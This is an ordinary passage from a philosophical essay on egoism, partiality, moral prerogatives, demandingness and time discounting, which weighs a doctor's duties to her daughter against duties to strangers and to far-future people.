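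In *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, Andes (2019) answers that either both principles are debunked or neither is. One of his replies draws on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory that people react emotionally to a moral question first and find reasons for their reaction afterwards. If moral judgement generally works like that, our belief in benevolence is as suspect as our belief in egoism. Andes puts more weight on the reply that debunking is irrelevant given how de Lazari-Radek and Singer themselves understand reason. Like Sidgwick, they believe we can see by reflection that some principles are true. If the doctor can see that her old age matters as much as her youth, it makes no difference what first inclined her ancestors to think so. Sidgwick similarly thought that the origins of a belief discredit it only if they tended to make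 it false.

The debunking argument also applies less well to prudence than it seems to. Natural selection favours traits that help us leave descendants, and a comfortable old age does little for that. Selection explains why the doctor fears being burned tomorrow, but not why she should care exactly as much about being burned at 80. Equal concern for all times in one's life seems almost as unlikely to have evolved as equal concern for all people. Parents' devotion to their children is the attitude that selection explains best, so if the argument succeeds, it undermines the doctor's partiality towards her daughter at least as much as her concern for herself.

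### An attack from two sides

Parfit thought that the evolutionary argument had some force but that egoism faced other objections. He had made two of them in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) against the self-interest theory, which holds that the rational thing to do is whatever makes one's own life as a whole go best. Unlike its main rivals, this theory is partial between people but impartial between times.

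| Theory | Does it matter whose interests they are? | Does it matter when? |
|---|---|---|
| Present-aim theory: do what best achieves your present aims | Yes | Yes |
| Self-interest theory | Yes | No |
| Impartial benevolence | No | No |

Suppose the doctor refuses to help strangers on the grounds that their interests are not hers and so give her no reason to act. A defender of the present-aim theory can ask why her interests at 80 should give her a reason to act now if she does not care about them now. If she replies that timing alone cannot matter, a defender of benevolence will ask why it should matter whose life it is, so her answer to each critic helps the other.

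Sidgwick wrote that if someone can ask why he should give up his own happiness for another person's, one can equally ask the egoist why he should give up a present pleasure for a greater one later. The second question is especially awkward for anyone who agrees with David Hume that the self is only a series of experiences. Sidgwick did not pursue it, because common sense never demands a reason for looking after oneself.

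Egoists have a good answer, which is compensation. If the doctor gives up a holiday now to be healthier at 80, she benefits from her own sacrifice, but if she gives it up for a stranger, someone else benefits. It isn't arbitrary to care about whether one will be compensated. But this answer works only if the woman of 80 is the same person as the doctor in a way that matters enough, which Parfit's other argument calls into question.

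### What survival consists in

Parfit denied that there is a deep fact about whether a future person is the same person as someone alive now. Most people assume that there always is one, and that this fact is what matters. On his view, a person's continued existence consists only in physical continuity, such as having the same living brain, and psychological continuity. He distinguished psychological continuity from connectedness, which consists of direct links such as memories, intentions later carried out, and lasting traits and beliefs. The doctor has many such links to her self of last year but may have very few to herself at three. She is still psychologically continuous with the three-year-old through an overlapping chain, because at four she was strongly connected to herself at three, at five to herself at four, and so on up to the present. Connectedness comes in degrees and can fade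 over the years even though the chain of continuity remains unbroken.

Parfit's main argument that identity is not what matters used an imaginary case of fission. Surgeons divide the doctor's brain and put each half into a new body, and two women wake up, each with her memories and character. If only one half had survived the operation, we would say that the doctor had survived. But she cannot be identical to two different people, and nothing makes her one of them rather than the other, so it seems that she no longer exists. Yet her relation to each woman is the same as it would have been if the other half had been lost, so the outcome can hardly be as bad for her as death. She had reason to care about the psychological relation, not the identity that accompanies it in ordinary life.

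Jacob Ross draws on such cases in a 2014 article subtitled *Fission and the Failure of Self-Interest*. It is hard to say how much a self-interested doctor should care about the two women before the operation. If she cares only about people identical to her, she should care about neither and spend all her savings today. If she cares fully about both, her self-interest covers two people, and after ten rounds of division it would cover 1,024, who could have very different lives and no great fondness for one another. If she gives each woman half her concern, she should mind either woman's pain only half as much as she would mind her own pain tomorrow had she never divided, even though it would hurt as much and happen to someone just as closely related to her. Egoism relied on a plain fact about where one person ends and another begins, and none of these answers seems to rest on such a fact.

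Parfit wrote that accepting his view, that there is no deep fact of identity, made him care less about the rest of his own life and about his death, and more about other people. The view does not strictly require this reaction. One could conclude instead that nobody has any special reason to care about their own future, which Parfit thought was defensible but not the only reasonable conclusion. One could also go on caring as before, since people cared about their futures long before they had a theory of identity, and a thirsty person does not want water any less after learning that it is only hydrogen and oxygen. But this last response does not show that such concern is rational, which is what Sidgwick's egoist claimed.

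### The doctor in the year 3000

In an ordinary lifetime all this makes little practical difference, because the doctor at 80 will still remember her daughter's childhood. It would matter more in a much longer life. Suppose that medicine overcomes ageing and she can expect to live for 1,400 years, the figure Bostrom uses for lives extended by advanced AI. In the year 3000 she will be about 1,009. She will remember nothing of the 2020s, speak a language that does not exist yet and have long since dropped every project she now has. Today she can arrange to spare either her distant self or a stranger a month of severe pain in that year.

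Sidgwick's axiom of prudence implies that timing alone does not change how much a person's pain matters to her. Her pain in the year 3000 matters as much as her pain next week, apart from the chance that she will not live to feel it. An egoist would put herself first, and would have a self-interested stake in events a thousand years away.

On Parfit's view, it depends on how fast her connections fade. Suppose everyone's pain gets a weight of 1, and the doctor gives her own pain an extra weight of 1,000 times the share of today's connections that remain. The rates of loss below are invented, but they show how much the result depends on them.

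| Connections kept from one year to the next | Remaining at 80 | Remaining in 3000 | Weight of her pain in 3000 (a stranger's = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 96% | 38% | 378 |
| 99.5% | 80% | 0.8% | 8.6 |
| 99% | 64% | 0.006% | 1.06 |

If she keeps 99 per cent of her connections each year, she still has strong reasons to save for her old age, but by the year 3000 she is barely distinguishable from the stranger. The medicine that extended her life might also preserve her memory. The 99.9 per cent row would then be more accurate, and her self-interest would widen to include centuries that she previously had only impartial reasons to care about.

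Bernard Williams gave a reason to doubt that connections are all that count. If someone tells you that you will be tortured tomorrow, but that all your memories will be erased first, you are still afraid. If that fear is rational, the doctor has reason to dread pain in 3000 even though she will have forgotten everything. But his case is less convincing when the pain comes after a thousand years of repair and replacement than when the same brain feels it a day later. It is also unclear how much of the fear is just a habit of thinking of oneself as either wholly there or wholly gone.

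If connections are what count, the doctor's special concern for her distant self shrinks, but her concern for the stranger doesn't grow. The stranger's figure of 1 in the table depends on assuming that the doctor is benevolent. Without that assumption, she has almost no reason to help her distant self or the stranger. Parfit's arguments therefore weaken egoism about the distant future but hardly affect it over the next few decades, when most of the doctor's conflicts with the general good arise.

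### Extending the self to other people

If someone else could share the relation that makes the doctor's future her own concern, her self-interest might reach other people too. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, a preprint written mainly with artificial minds in mind, proposes exactly this as a way out of Sidgwick's dualism. It treats a person's identity as a pattern of information, including memories, values and relationships, that other people can partly carry. An agent with pattern u should maximise

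S = Σ c(i) × w(i),

where w(i) is the well-being of individual i and c(i), between 0 and 1, is how much of the agent's pattern that individual carries. (This w is not the weight w used earlier.) Egoism sets c at 1 for oneself and 0 for everyone else, and utilitarianism sets it at 1 for everyone. Hendrycks argues that the right values are in between. A daughter who has grown up with the doctor's habits and stories carries a good deal of her pattern, so in caring for the girl the doctor is partly caring for herself. In the year 3000, a stranger who had inherited her values might even be closer to her than the 1,009-year-old who had lost them.

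This explains partiality, but shared information only loosely matches reasonable concern. A blackmailer who has read all the doctor's private letters has information about her that nobody else has. Her daughter, as a newborn, shared hardly any of her memories or values, but the doctor did not love her less for that. An egoist can also ask why the well-being of someone who resembles or remembers him should count as his own good, and calling it self-interest does not answer the question.

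For concern about the long-run future, how the formula handles numbers matters more. To avoid counting the same thing repeatedly, Hendrycks divides the credit for each piece of the pattern among everyone who carries it. Suppose one of the doctor's values makes up a tenth of her pattern and n people share it. Each person gets 0.1/n for it. Multiplying each share by that person's well-being and adding the results gives 0.1 times the group's average well-being, whatever n is. At any one moment, then, a galaxy of people who shared that value would contribute no more through it than a village of equally well-off people. The strong longtermist argument depends on a larger population counting for more, so someone could extend her self-interest to every person who will ever share anything with her and still see no reason to prefer 10^24 future people to a few thousand.

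## Moral permission to favour oneself and one's own

Even if the doctor has good enough reason to put herself and her daughter first, doing so may still be wrong. Bernard Williams and Susan Wolf helped shape the modern debate about whether morality permits it by asking what would become of someone who always did whatever was impartially best.

### Williams's rescuer and Wolf's saints

Williams imagined a man who can rescue only one of two people in danger and chooses his wife. If the man first reminded himself that morality allows husbands to put their wives first in such emergencies, Williams thought he would have "one thought too many". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* explains that her place in his life justifies the rescue without the support of a general principle. This is awkward for defenders of permissions as well as for utilitarians, because the extra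 thought is an appeal to a permission. Defenders can answer that a permission may make an act acceptable even if the agent never thinks of it, as the law of self-defence does for someone fending off an attacker.

Williams also objected that utilitarianism attacks people's integrity, by which he meant wholeness, not honesty. People have what he called ground projects, the deep commitments that make their lives worth living. A utilitarian has to be ready to drop any of these whenever doing so would have better results overall, and that depends largely on what everyone else wants and does. In one of his examples, George is offered a job making weapons of mass destruction. If he refuses, his family will be poor and someone who would do more harm will take the job. In another, Jim can stop the murder of twenty villagers by killing one himself. Williams supposed that utilitarianism was right about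 Jim, though readers often take both examples as cases where it gives the wrong answer. He objected to how it reaches its answers, which turns a person into a channel between everybody's projects and the best decision. If everybody includes 10^24 future people, the doctor's own projects will hardly ever affect the decision.

Williams did give impartiality a place in ordinary moral thought, as one consideration among others, with no fixed formula for weighing them against each other. He can therefore explain why the doctor need not let impartial calculations decide how she lives, but he gives her little help in deciding how much of her life she may keep for herself.

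Wolf (1982), in *Moral Saints*, defined a moral saint as someone whose every action is as morally good as possible. Her Loving Saint finds all his happiness in other people's and gives up a fishing trip without regret. Her Rational Saint wants the trip as much as anyone would but never lets himself take it. Wolf suspected that the Loving Saint had never really loved fishing, and that the Rational Saint hated himself or feared damnation. Adams (1984), in *Saints*, replied that real saints are nothing like this. St Francis was eccentric, Gandhi offended people by being very truthful, and an exceptional capacity for joy is more typical of saints than gloom. This is a good answer to the charge that saints are dull, but it does not address Wolf's other complaint, that a saint can keep an interest in the oboe only by happy accident and cannot encourage it for its own sake.

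Wolf thought it absurd to deny that Mother Teresa was a morally better person than Katharine Hepburn, but she thought Hepburn was just as reasonable a role model. On this view, the doctor can agree that giving away the 6,000 dollars would be morally better and still have a sound and not especially selfish reason to keep it.

### A utilitarian case for loving one's own children

Utilitarians do not want a world full of saints either. *The Special Obligations Objection* points out that most people need friends, partners and family to stay healthy and motivated. Someone who tried to be impartial all the time might burn out and do less good over a lifetime. The philosopher Peter Railton made a similar point in 1984 when he described a "sophisticated consequentialist". She hugs her daughter out of love, without first calculating the consequences, but she would try to live differently if she came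 to think that her way of life was morally indefensible.

This still gives her no permission, because, as Lange observes, Railton's account requires her to be partial when partiality does the most good and forbids it otherwise. Wolf adds that only weak and rather peculiar passions could survive the knowledge that one will abandon them as soon as they stop serving the general interest. That seems too strong. A mother would rethink a way of life that was starving other people's children, and nobody would think less of her love because she did.

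A more serious difficulty is that the defence depends on how much good the doctor's devotion does compared with the alternatives. Wolf considered only the living, and still thought that the happiness one well-rounded life adds is tiny compared with what the same person could do for the sick and the starving. Once the long-run future is included, the case for the doctor's devotion rests almost entirely on whether it makes her more useful to people who do not exist yet. Reading to her daughter at bedtime might do so by giving her rest, but paying the school fees probably would not.

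### What partiality rests on

If good effects do not justify partiality, a person's own projects might. On this project view, which descends from Williams, the doctor may favour her daughter because raising her is one of the commitments that make the doctor's life her own. It likewise permits her to practise the drums when she could be doing something more useful. But the view explains permissions better than duties, because it does not show why she would wrong someone by giving up her daughter but not by giving up the drums. Its defenders reply that some projects are joint and create duties between the people who share them. The view also does not inherently favour people nearby. If AI safety research were the doctor's life's work, the view would support spending evenings on it as strongly as spending them with her daughter.

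On the relationship view, a mother has reasons to favour her daughter because of the relationship itself. This is close to common sense, though a loving mother usually thinks about her daughter, not their relationship. Versions based on a shared history also have difficulty explaining why parents owe a great deal to a newborn on the first day.

On the individuals view, a mother's reason to favour her daughter is the daughter's own worth, and their relationship only enables the mother to respond to it. This fits how love feels. But strangers have the same worth, and critics object that the view ends up denying them any claim on the mother, which is hard to believe when the stranger is a child dying of malaria.

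Parfit objected to any morality that gives different parents different aims. Suppose the doctor and a colleague can each give their own child one hour of tuition or the other's child two hours, and neither knows what the other will choose. Whatever the colleague does, the doctor's daughter gets more if the doctor teaches her. If both parents reason like this, each child gets one hour, when each could have had two. Parfit noted that a small revision would solve the problem by requiring people to cooperate in such cases when enough others will. But this works only among people who can help each other, and people in the distant future can do nothing for us.

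None of these accounts explains very well why the doctor may favour herself. The relationship view does worst, since she has no history of encounters with herself. One recent argument bases partiality towards both oneself and others on special duties. The doctor owes her daughter care, and she also owes it to herself to look after her own health and develop her talents. If morality requires these things, it must allow her to spend time and money on them. The argument also explains why her partiality has limits, since her duty to feed her daughter does not permit her to move her daughter up a hospital waiting list.

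Williams thought duties to oneself were fraudulent. He thought people invent them because they already assume that only an obligation can outweigh another obligation. Such duties also raise an old puzzle about how they could bind anyone. A person who is owed something can usually release whoever owes it, so the doctor could apparently release herself whenever she liked. If she could not, she would sometimes do wrong by sacrificing herself for a stranger. Defenders of the argument accept this in a few cases, such as when someone throws away a career they have trained for since childhood. Most people would say that the doctor is permitted to look after herself but not required to.

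### Scheffler's prerogative

How much she may keep is a matter of quantity, and the philosopher Samuel Scheffler proposed a way to limit it in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). The doctor may decline the impartially best act if

L ≤ M × C,

where L is what others lose if she declines, C is what the best act would cost her, and M is a fixed number greater than 1. At M = 1 she would have to count herself like anyone else. Scheffler meant the extra weight to cover people's projects and commitments as well as their comfort, so the doctor can count her daughter's schooling as part of C.

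Suppose, as before, that the better schooling is worth a hundredth of a life. The table shows how large M must be for her to be permitted to spend her 6,000 dollars on the fees, or on an operation that would save her own life.

| Best alternative use of the money | Expected lives lost if she declines | Smallest M that permits the fees | Smallest M that permits the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 1.5 | 150 | 1.5 |
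| AI safety, 10^14 future people | 6,000 | 600,000 | 6,000 |
| AI safety, 10^18 future people | 60 million | 6 billion | 60 million |
| AI safety, 10^24 future people | 6 × 10^13 | 6 × 10^15 | 6 × 10^13 |

Kagan objected that the same formula would permit people to harm others for gain. An M of 150 is just high enough to permit the doctor to pay the fees instead of buying bednets. If she could get the fees only by killing a stranger for 6,000 dollars, M × C would be 150 × 0.01 = 1.5, which is more than the one life others would lose, so the formula would permit her to kill him. The formula compares only the sizes of losses, so it makes no difference whether she causes a loss or fails to prevent it.

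The obvious reply is to apply the formula only to refusals to help, and to add a side-constraint against harming people. Cottingham defends a constrained partialism of this kind in *The ethical credentials of partiality*. An entrepreneur may make his nephew a director of the family firm, but a judge may not decide a case in her cousin's favour, because she has no right to give verdicts as favours.

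The reply works, but it relies on a constraint, and Scheffler had left constraints out of his theory because he could find no convincing rationale for them. The importance of having a life of one's own does not justify the constraint, since the stranger whom the doctor kills loses no more than the stranger she fails to save. The constraint needs another basis, such as the stranger's rights. Cottingham starts from partiality and hopes to derive respect for everyone through feelings of benevolence that most people share, but he concedes that no argument will compel every rational being to agree.

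### Demands that bypass the present poor

Mogensen argues that philosophers who object to utilitarianism as too demanding have usually mistaken what it requires. They object that it would have people in rich countries give most of what they own to people in extreme poverty. But if the long-run future matters as much as it seems to, he argues, a utilitarian should put her money into improving it, and her duty to people who are badly off today is almost always outweighed. He cites a suggestion by the economist Tyler Cowen that utilitarians might even have to take from today's poor and give to today's rich, who earn higher returns on their wealth and so might do more for growth over the centuries. Mogensen grants that the economics is open to doubt, but utilitarians now need an argument to avoid that conclusion.

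He also shows that the demand does not depend on the value of creating happy people. A billion people at a time for a billion years comes to about 10^16 lives. Infantile Tay-Sachs disease affects about one in 320,000 newborns in the United States, and at that rate it would kill more than 30 billion children. Most wretched lives would therefore be in the future, so the demand would still apply to someone who cared only about preventing them.

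This shift undermines several familiar ways of handling the complaint. Railton and Elizabeth Ashford blamed the state of the world: morality asks a lot because extreme poverty is a permanent emergency. Mogensen answers with a model from the economics of growth, in which everyone within a generation is equally rich. The best share of output to save is roughly

s = (r − δ) / (ηr),

where r is the return on capital, δ is the chance of extinction in each period and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With r at 4 per cent, δ at 0.1 per cent and η at 1, s is 97.5 per cent. Nobody in this society is poor, yet each generation must save nearly everything it produces. The model is crude, but an early attempt to make it more realistic still led to savings of up to half of net income.

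Another defence, due to Liam Murphy, is that no one has to sacrifice more than she would have to if everyone did their part from now on. This reduces what each person must give to relieve poverty, because many donors could share the burden, but it doesn't reduce what she must do for the long-run future. Savings and precautions achieve most when later generations also save and take precautions, so the more others do their part, the more the doctor's own contribution can achieve and the more she has to sacrifice.

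Murphy and David Sobel also pointed out that a morality that lets the rich keep their money is itself demanding, because it requires the poor to go without. Counted that way, utilitarianism looked no more demanding than its rivals. But if the money it requires people to give goes to the future, most of the people it is meant to help would not have existed otherwise, so they could hardly complain of having been left worse off unless their lives were not worth living. People in poverty now go without help, so utilitarianism demands a great deal of both the doctor and the children at risk of malaria. Mogensen says that losing this last defence inclines him to find the theory less plausible.

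### Why no fixed multiplier works

Take again the act worth 10^15 expected lives, a one in a billion chance of saving 10^24 people, and suppose that it would cost the doctor her life. She may decline only if M is at least 10^15. But M is the same number in every choice she makes. With M that high:

- she could refuse a one in 100,000 risk of death that was certain to save everyone now alive, because 10^15 × 10^-5 is 10 billion, which is more than the world's population;
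- she could let a billion strangers die to avoid an injury that cost her a millionth of a life.

A modest M, by contrast, demands too much. If M is 1,000, she must die for a one in 10^20 chance of saving 10^24 people, since the expected number of lives saved is 10,000. Larger estimates of the number of future people make both problems worse. Mogensen calculates that, on one of Bostrom's estimates, the agent would need an M above 10^20 to be permitted to refuse to die for a barely perceptible reduction in existential risk. With an M that high, nobody could be required to save billions of people for certain if it meant running even a tiny fraction of the risk of driving to the supermarket.

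Someone who refuses to multiply tiny chances by enormous numbers can keep M at 1,000 and escape some of this. In that case, her attitude to risk protects her, but only while the chances stay tiny.

### Whether a cap is arbitrary

A different kind of limit caps the total sacrifice, regardless of the ratio. Once the doctor has given up some amount K over her life, morality requires nothing more of her, however much others stand to gain. Rules such as giving a tenth of one's income work roughly like this. The cap does not depend on L, so adding future people cannot raise it.

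*The Special Obligations Objection* argues that every moderate view is arbitrary. If the doctor must let her own child die to save some number of strangers, a moderate has to explain why it is that number and not one more or one fewer. Only someone who would save the child however many strangers would die, or someone who counts everyone equally, doesn't have to explain this. But some people are tall even though there is no exact height at which people become tall, so the lack of an exact number is a weak argument against limits in general.

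When Wolf called a cut-off on altruism "artificial and gratuitous", she meant a limit on how much altruism deserves praise. A limit on what morality requires is different because it leaves the doctor free to give more and to be a better person for doing so.

There is also a principled reason to prefer a cap to a multiplier. If she may favour herself because she has a life of her own to lead, what matters is how much of that life she has left after she has done her part. M cannot protect this, because it applies to one choice at a time. It could require her to give 6,000 dollars this year, then apply again next year, and so on until she had nothing left. This reason doesn't fix the level of the cap, but it rules out levels that would leave her hardly any life of her own.

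The cap's main weakness is that a doctor who had already given K could refuse to give one more dollar to save a billion people. The cap could instead rise with the stakes and level off, so that she owes little when little is at stake and never more than, say, a fifth of all the good in her life. She would then have to give the extra dollar and run small risks to save everyone, but she would not have to die for 10^15 expected lives. Nor would she have to die to save all eight billion people now alive, though many people would think that she should. If they also think that she may refuse to die for the 10^15, no limit based on expected lives can fit both judgments, because 10^15 is the larger number. They have to treat lives she is sure to save differently from lives she has a tiny chance of saving.

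The cap protects only the person who gives, however high it is. If the doctor owes 6,000 dollars and has to send it where it will do the most good, then on most of the estimates above it goes to AI safety research, and the children at risk of malaria get none of it.

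## Whether close ties justify caring less about distant generations

The children at risk of malaria would have a stronger claim to the doctor's money if people in the distant future counted for less than people alive now. Pure time preference is the simplest way to get that result, and even a tiny rate has enormous effects over long periods. Riedener supposes that a benefit in any year is 99.99 per cent as important as the same benefit a year earlier. On that assumption, our interests are more than 10^43 times as important as those of people a million years from now. Even 10^24 people living then would together count for far less than one person alive today.

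The same rate of 0.01 per cent a year has little effect on the nearer centuries, since a benefit a thousand years away keeps about 90 per cent of its weight. Suppose ten billion people are born each century for a million years, or 10^14 people in all. At this rate, they count for as much as a trillion people today. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious AI figures, 100 dollars spent on AI safety would then do as much good as saving one present life, which is still 40 times what the same sum achieves when spent on bednets. Bednets do more good only if the rate is above roughly half a per cent. Some economists use rates that high. William Nordhaus used 1.5 per cent in his work on climate change, whereas Nicholas Stern rejected pure time preference and used 0.1 per cent only to allow for the chance of human extinction.

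Riedener argues against pure time preference with a thought experiment in which the whole universe freezes at midnight tonight for a thousand years and then carries on, and nobody notices. Your partner's birthday, which seemed to be tomorrow, is a thousand years away, but you have just as much reason to buy a present. At Nordhaus's discount rate, your partner's pleasure would be worth about a three-millionth of what you thought. If that is absurd, distance in time does not matter in itself, though something that usually goes with it still might.

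### Kinship between generations

*The only ethical argument for positive δ?*, by Mogensen, examines whether family ties could justify a positive rate of pure time preference, which economists write as δ. Philosophers usually object to time preference on the grounds that being born later does not lower anyone's moral status. Mogensen replies that he cares more about his wife than about anyone else without thinking that other people have a lower status. His reason is agent-relative, meaning that it depends on his relationship to her. The next generation consists of our children, nieces and nephews, and the one after that of our grandchildren. If we may be less partial to more distant relatives, each generation may count for a little less than the one before.

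Parfit dealt with this idea in less than a page. He thought that special ties make no difference when we inflict grave harm. Mogensen finds that hard to believe, because diverting a runaway trolley from five people onto one seems much worse if the one is your own child. Parfit also pointed out that a constant discount rate would eventually make our descendants count for less than strangers alive today. Mogensen accepts this and concludes that the rate must fall over time. Later generations may then want to reverse earlier generations' plans, which economists tend to regard as incoherent. This doesn't trouble Mogensen, since later generations are different people with different relatives.

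Mogensen acknowledges that kinship justifies discounting only one's own descendants. Many people in rich countries have no relatives in poor ones, now or in the future, so kinship gives them no reason to prefer funding clinics there today to protecting later inhabitants from climate change. The discount rate also varies from person to person, because different people have different descendants. And a descendant must never count for less than a living stranger. Anyone who discounted people living 500 years from now at 1.5 per cent a year would therefore have to value one of their own relatives today as much as 1,710 living strangers, which he considers excessive clan loyalty.

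He tries to loosen these limits by appealing to reasons that people have jointly. Suppose Hiroko's son, Nadezhda's daughter and a stranger to both families are drowning, and Hiroko and Nadezhda can save exactly two of them, but only by working together. They clearly have most reason to save the two children. But Hiroko alone has no reason to prefer that Nadezhda's daughter, rather than the stranger, is saved along with her son, so the reason to save both children belongs to Hiroko and Nadezhda jointly. Everyone now alive might likewise have a joint reason to favour the next generation, all of whom will be somebody's children, and to favour later generations progressively less. On this view no future people are unrelated to us, so a single rate makes sense. The limit set by living strangers remains, because it is only an accident that nobody exists outside the world community, and we would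 also owe something to human beings on another planet if we discovered them.

This is a reasonable model for a climate treaty. It is less clear how it applies to the doctor, who decides alone what to do with her 6,000 dollars. Mogensen leaves open whether a group's reasons require anything of its members. For an individual, kinship could even count against caring less about distant generations. As Riedener notes, a random person living ten thousand years from now may be no less related to you than a random person today. If the daughter's line survives and spreads, much of humanity may be descended from the doctor by then.

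### Sharing a moment in time

In *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, Lloyd (2021) defends the view that closeness in time always strengthens some duties, including the duty to save lives. Most philosophers dismiss this view. Lloyd imagines a woman trapped for life in a bunker with two missile launchers, only one of which she can disable. One missile will kill the 5,000 inhabitants of a town in five days. The other will kill the 6,000 inhabitants of another town in seventy years. Many people with whom Lloyd discussed the case thought she should save the 5,000.

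Survey answers are more mixed. In a 2003 survey by Shane Frederick, 64 per cent of respondents said that a death from pollution next year and one in 100 years would be equally bad. But when he asked how many lives a programme would have to save in 100 years to match one that saves 100 lives this year, the median answer was 324, which amounts to a discount of about 1.2 per cent a year. Lloyd points out that the answers are compatible, since two deaths can be equally bad even if we have a stronger duty to prevent the nearer one. It is also hard to isolate attitudes to time as such in the bunker case. Someone could choose to save the 5,000 because somebody might evacuate the second town before the seventy years are up, or because many of its future inhabitants do not exist yet.

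Lloyd explains the intuition by appealing to what people living at about the same time share. At any moment, a person can still influence only some events, and she can have duties only regarding those events. The woman in the bunker today and the people of the first town in five days' time can influence almost all the same events. By the time the people of the second town face the missile, they will be unable to influence seventy years of the events that she can influence today. Lloyd suggests that sharing responsibility for the same events is a morally important relationship, like friendship, and strengthens the duty to help.

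Lloyd admits that he cannot yet define how much two such regions overlap. If the overlap depends on which events people can influence, a frozen millennium would not reduce it, because nothing happens in those thousand years. The argument would then give no reason to discount, although he holds that time always counts. Small children, who make up many of the people bednets save, are another difficulty. They have no duties yet, so they share no burden with the doctor, and the argument gives her no extra reason to save them.

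### The floor set by concern for strangers

Discounts based on relationships face a more general objection. Riedener asks us to suppose that half of humanity descends from human-like aliens who arrived long ago, so the doctor is not even distantly related to them. She would still owe these people considerable concern, and a chance to help a quadrillion of them would outweigh almost anything else she could do. Her remotest descendants are at least as closely related to her as these people are, so kinship can lower the weight of distant generations only to that of an unrelated contemporary. The same is true of gratitude, compensation and friendship. We may owe more to people who have helped us, or whom we have harmed, but we still owe a good deal to people with no such connection to us.

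Given this floor, the kinship argument doesn't affect the doctor's choice between charities. The children at risk of malaria are also strangers to her, so kinship gives her no reason to prefer them to people in the distant future. Kinship might still support spending on her daughter, but not strongly enough to outweigh the interests of large future populations. Mogensen thinks the weight of our remote descendants, compared with our own, should plausibly never drop below 1/500. He accepts that large future populations could then dominate decisions about investment, and that present people may have to make very great sacrifices for them.

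Lloyd's view favours the malaria charity, at least when the people it saves are old enough to have duties, because they are alive at the same time as the doctor. But he also accepts a minimum weight for distant lives. If their weight kept falling at a constant rate, there would be some date so remote that saving one person today mattered more than saving a billion people then, which he finds extremely implausible. There is also a general duty to save people that does not depend on any tie. His discount therefore levels off, and the choice between charities depends on the level at which it does. He considers a donor who could spend 3,500 dollars to save one life through a malaria charity, or to save an expected 500 lives, nearly all of them in the very distant future, by reducing the risk of extinction from biotechnology. The donor should choose the malaria charity if distant lives count for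 clearly less than 1/500 as much as present ones, and Lloyd thinks they well might.

His 500 lives are few by longtermist standards. On the AI figures used earlier, the weight would have to be much lower.

| Expected number of future people | Lives saved per 100 dollars of AI safety work | Weight of a future life at which bednets do equally well |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 100 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 10^18 | 1 million | 1 in 40 million |
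| 10^24 | 1 trillion | 1 in 40 trillion |

A weight of 1 in 40 trillion would mean saving one person today rather than a far-future population 5,000 times the size of today's. Hardly anyone who takes the general duty to save people seriously could set the minimum weight that low.

### A Zen teacher and a sperm donor

Riedener therefore looks for a reason to care less about far-future people than about living strangers. He assumes an objective list theory of welfare, which counts things such as friendship and achievement as good for people whether or not they want them. He also assumes that far-future lives will be radically unlike ours in ways we cannot foresee. For example, people might sense magnetic fields and attend concerts in which magnets move around them, or friends might merge with one another. Finally, he assumes that our influence on these lives is extremely indirect.

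Riedener's argument from authenticity starts with Leah, who teaches Zen in Melbourne. She took it up through a former partner, but she finds meditation tedious and does not really believe the philosophy or think she understands it. She feels at home only in her modern dance classes. Her life seems inauthentic because she organises it around something she does not appreciate. For Riedener, appreciating a value means responding to it in thought, feeling or desire because of what makes it valuable. Someone who has lost their sense of taste cannot appreciate a good soup in this sense, even if they sincerely compliment the cook. He thinks that, other things being equal, we have weaker reasons to do something if doing it would be inauthentic.

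If the doctor gives to AI safety research for the sake of far-future people, she is in a worse position than Leah. She could not appreciate a magnet concert, and she does not even know whether there will be any. She can want only that people have whatever will be good for them. When she gives to a malaria charity, she does not know whom she will help either, but she knows roughly what she is giving them: years with their families, schooling, friends. Riedener argues that it is not enough for her to care about art or friendship in general, whatever forms they take, because if you find Arnold Schoenberg's music unnerving, it would be inauthentic to promote it just because it is art.

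This answer overlooks that we can care about a person directly. If the doctor's daughter loved Schoenberg, the doctor could pay for the lessons without pretence, because she would be doing it for her daughter. Her concern for unknown people in the distant future is much thinner, but so is her concern for an unknown child with malaria. The argument is also weaker when the aim is to prevent misery. Freedom from pain can be on an objective list of what is good for people, and the doctor knows what pain is like. Riedener accepts that if hedonism were true, and only pleasure and pain mattered, we could care authentically about far-future pleasure.

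The argument from meaning does not depend so heavily on what the doctor can appreciate. Egan donates sperm in Buenos Aires. Djamila raises the resulting child, Imani, alone and devotedly, and Imani has a very good life. Fifty years later Egan meets Imani and says that her life gives his as much meaning as it gives Djamila's. That seems wrong, but the reason is hard to identify. Imani would not have existed without either of them, and Egan may have had good data showing that the sperm bank's children do well. Djamila's greater influence does not fully explain the difference either. Even if Egan had once hailed a taxi that would otherwise have run Imani over, started the pub quarrel where her future parents-in-law met, and fired the man who later gave her the job of her life, Djamila's life would still gain more meaning from Imani's.

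Riedener's explanation is that our lives gain meaning from good things that express who we are. When a vase shatters, the breakage expresses its fragility. If someone clearing up the pieces finds a lost bracelet under the sofa, the discovery doesn't express that fragility, although the vase helped to cause it. Imani's love of the accordion and her loyalty to her friends express Djamila's care, but hardly anything about Egan. A donor to AI safety research is connected to a happy life a million years from now much as Egan is to Imani, but with vastly more accidents in between. Riedener therefore concludes that we have more reason to benefit people whose good can reflect our own concern and effort.

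### Whether the doctor's life can weaken a stranger's claim

Both arguments concern how an act affects the life of the person who performs it, and it is puzzling how that could reduce what she owes to someone else. Suppose one of the doctor's patients has built his life around a religion that does not move her, and treating him adds little meaning to her life. He is still just as entitled to treatment. Or suppose a science fiction enthusiast is genuinely moved by the idea of magnet concerts. If authenticity affected the strength of other people's claims, far-future people would have a stronger claim on the enthusiast than on the doctor, which is hard to accept.

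Riedener replies that authenticity and meaning at least support prerogatives, since morality cannot require people to ignore them altogether. That is plausible and close to what Williams said about integrity. But future people still matter equally under a prerogative, which only allows the doctor not to act on that every time.

Riedener also denies that acting authentically has to be self-centred. In his example, Kaya, a gifted Eritrean politician, could do slightly more good by becoming a consultant and donating money to improve conditions on Chinese factory farms. She stays in politics because she cares about her fellow citizens and about girls' education. Her choice seems admirable, he writes, at least if the difference in good is not too vast, but the argument for strong longtermism depends on vast differences.

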